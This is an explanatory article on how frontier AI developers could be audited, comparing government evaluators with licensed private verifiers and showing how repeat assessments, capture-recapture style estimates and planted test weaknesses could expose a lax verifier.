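A government evaluator would not need a developer's payment or permission. With the right legal powers, it could inspect developers without notice, demand records and compare evidence from every company. It could also use classified weapons information that a private firm may not have. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests unreleased models, although companies give it access voluntarily.

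Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, staff and agility to evaluate AI developers. The FAA's thinly staffed oversight of Boeing supports this doubt. A government may also want its country's AI companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, which would give it a motive to overlook problems. If it does all the evaluations itself, outsiders may have no second opinion to compare with its own.

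Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that independent verifiers could keep the facts separate from political decisions. Scholl thinks this is unrealistic and points out that good evidence of safety has not kept vaccines out of politics. Private verifiers would not be fully insulated from politics if a political appointee could revoke their licences.

Governments can repeat a sample of the verifiers' evaluations. If six developers each had two assessments a year, a public team that repeated three of the 12 would check a quarter of the verifiers' work. The team would need people as skilled as the verifiers, but far fewer of them.

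### Finding a bad verifier before a disaster

Repeat assessments can show whether two verifiers agree, and can also help the supervisor estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one verifier reports 20 genuine weaknesses at a developer. The supervisor then sends a second verifier, who has not seen the first report and finds 15, including 12 that were in that report. The first verifier found 12 of the second's 15, which suggests that it detects about 80% of weaknesses. By the same reasoning, the second detects 12 out of 20, or 60%. If the first verifier's 20 findings are 80% of the total, there are about 25 weaknesses. The verifiers found 23 between them, so both probably missed about two. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by tagging some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

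One comparison gives only a rough answer, because finding 12 out of 15 weaknesses is consistent with a true detection rate from about 52% to 96%. Several comparisons would narrow the range. Someone also has to confirm that the weaknesses are real. Otherwise, a verifier that invents problems will make its rivals look careless.

The method also assumes that a weakness one verifier misses is no harder for the other to find than one the first finds. If the developer hides a model from both, their lists may match closely, and both will look more thorough than they are. Planting weaknesses can help. A few of the developer's security staff, sworn to secrecy, could disable a safety monitor in a test system or bury an alarming result in the records, and the supervisor could see whether the verifier noticed. None of the five sets of rules explicitly requires such tests. The FRONTIER Act comes closest,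 since it lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for assessments and order new assessments at any time.
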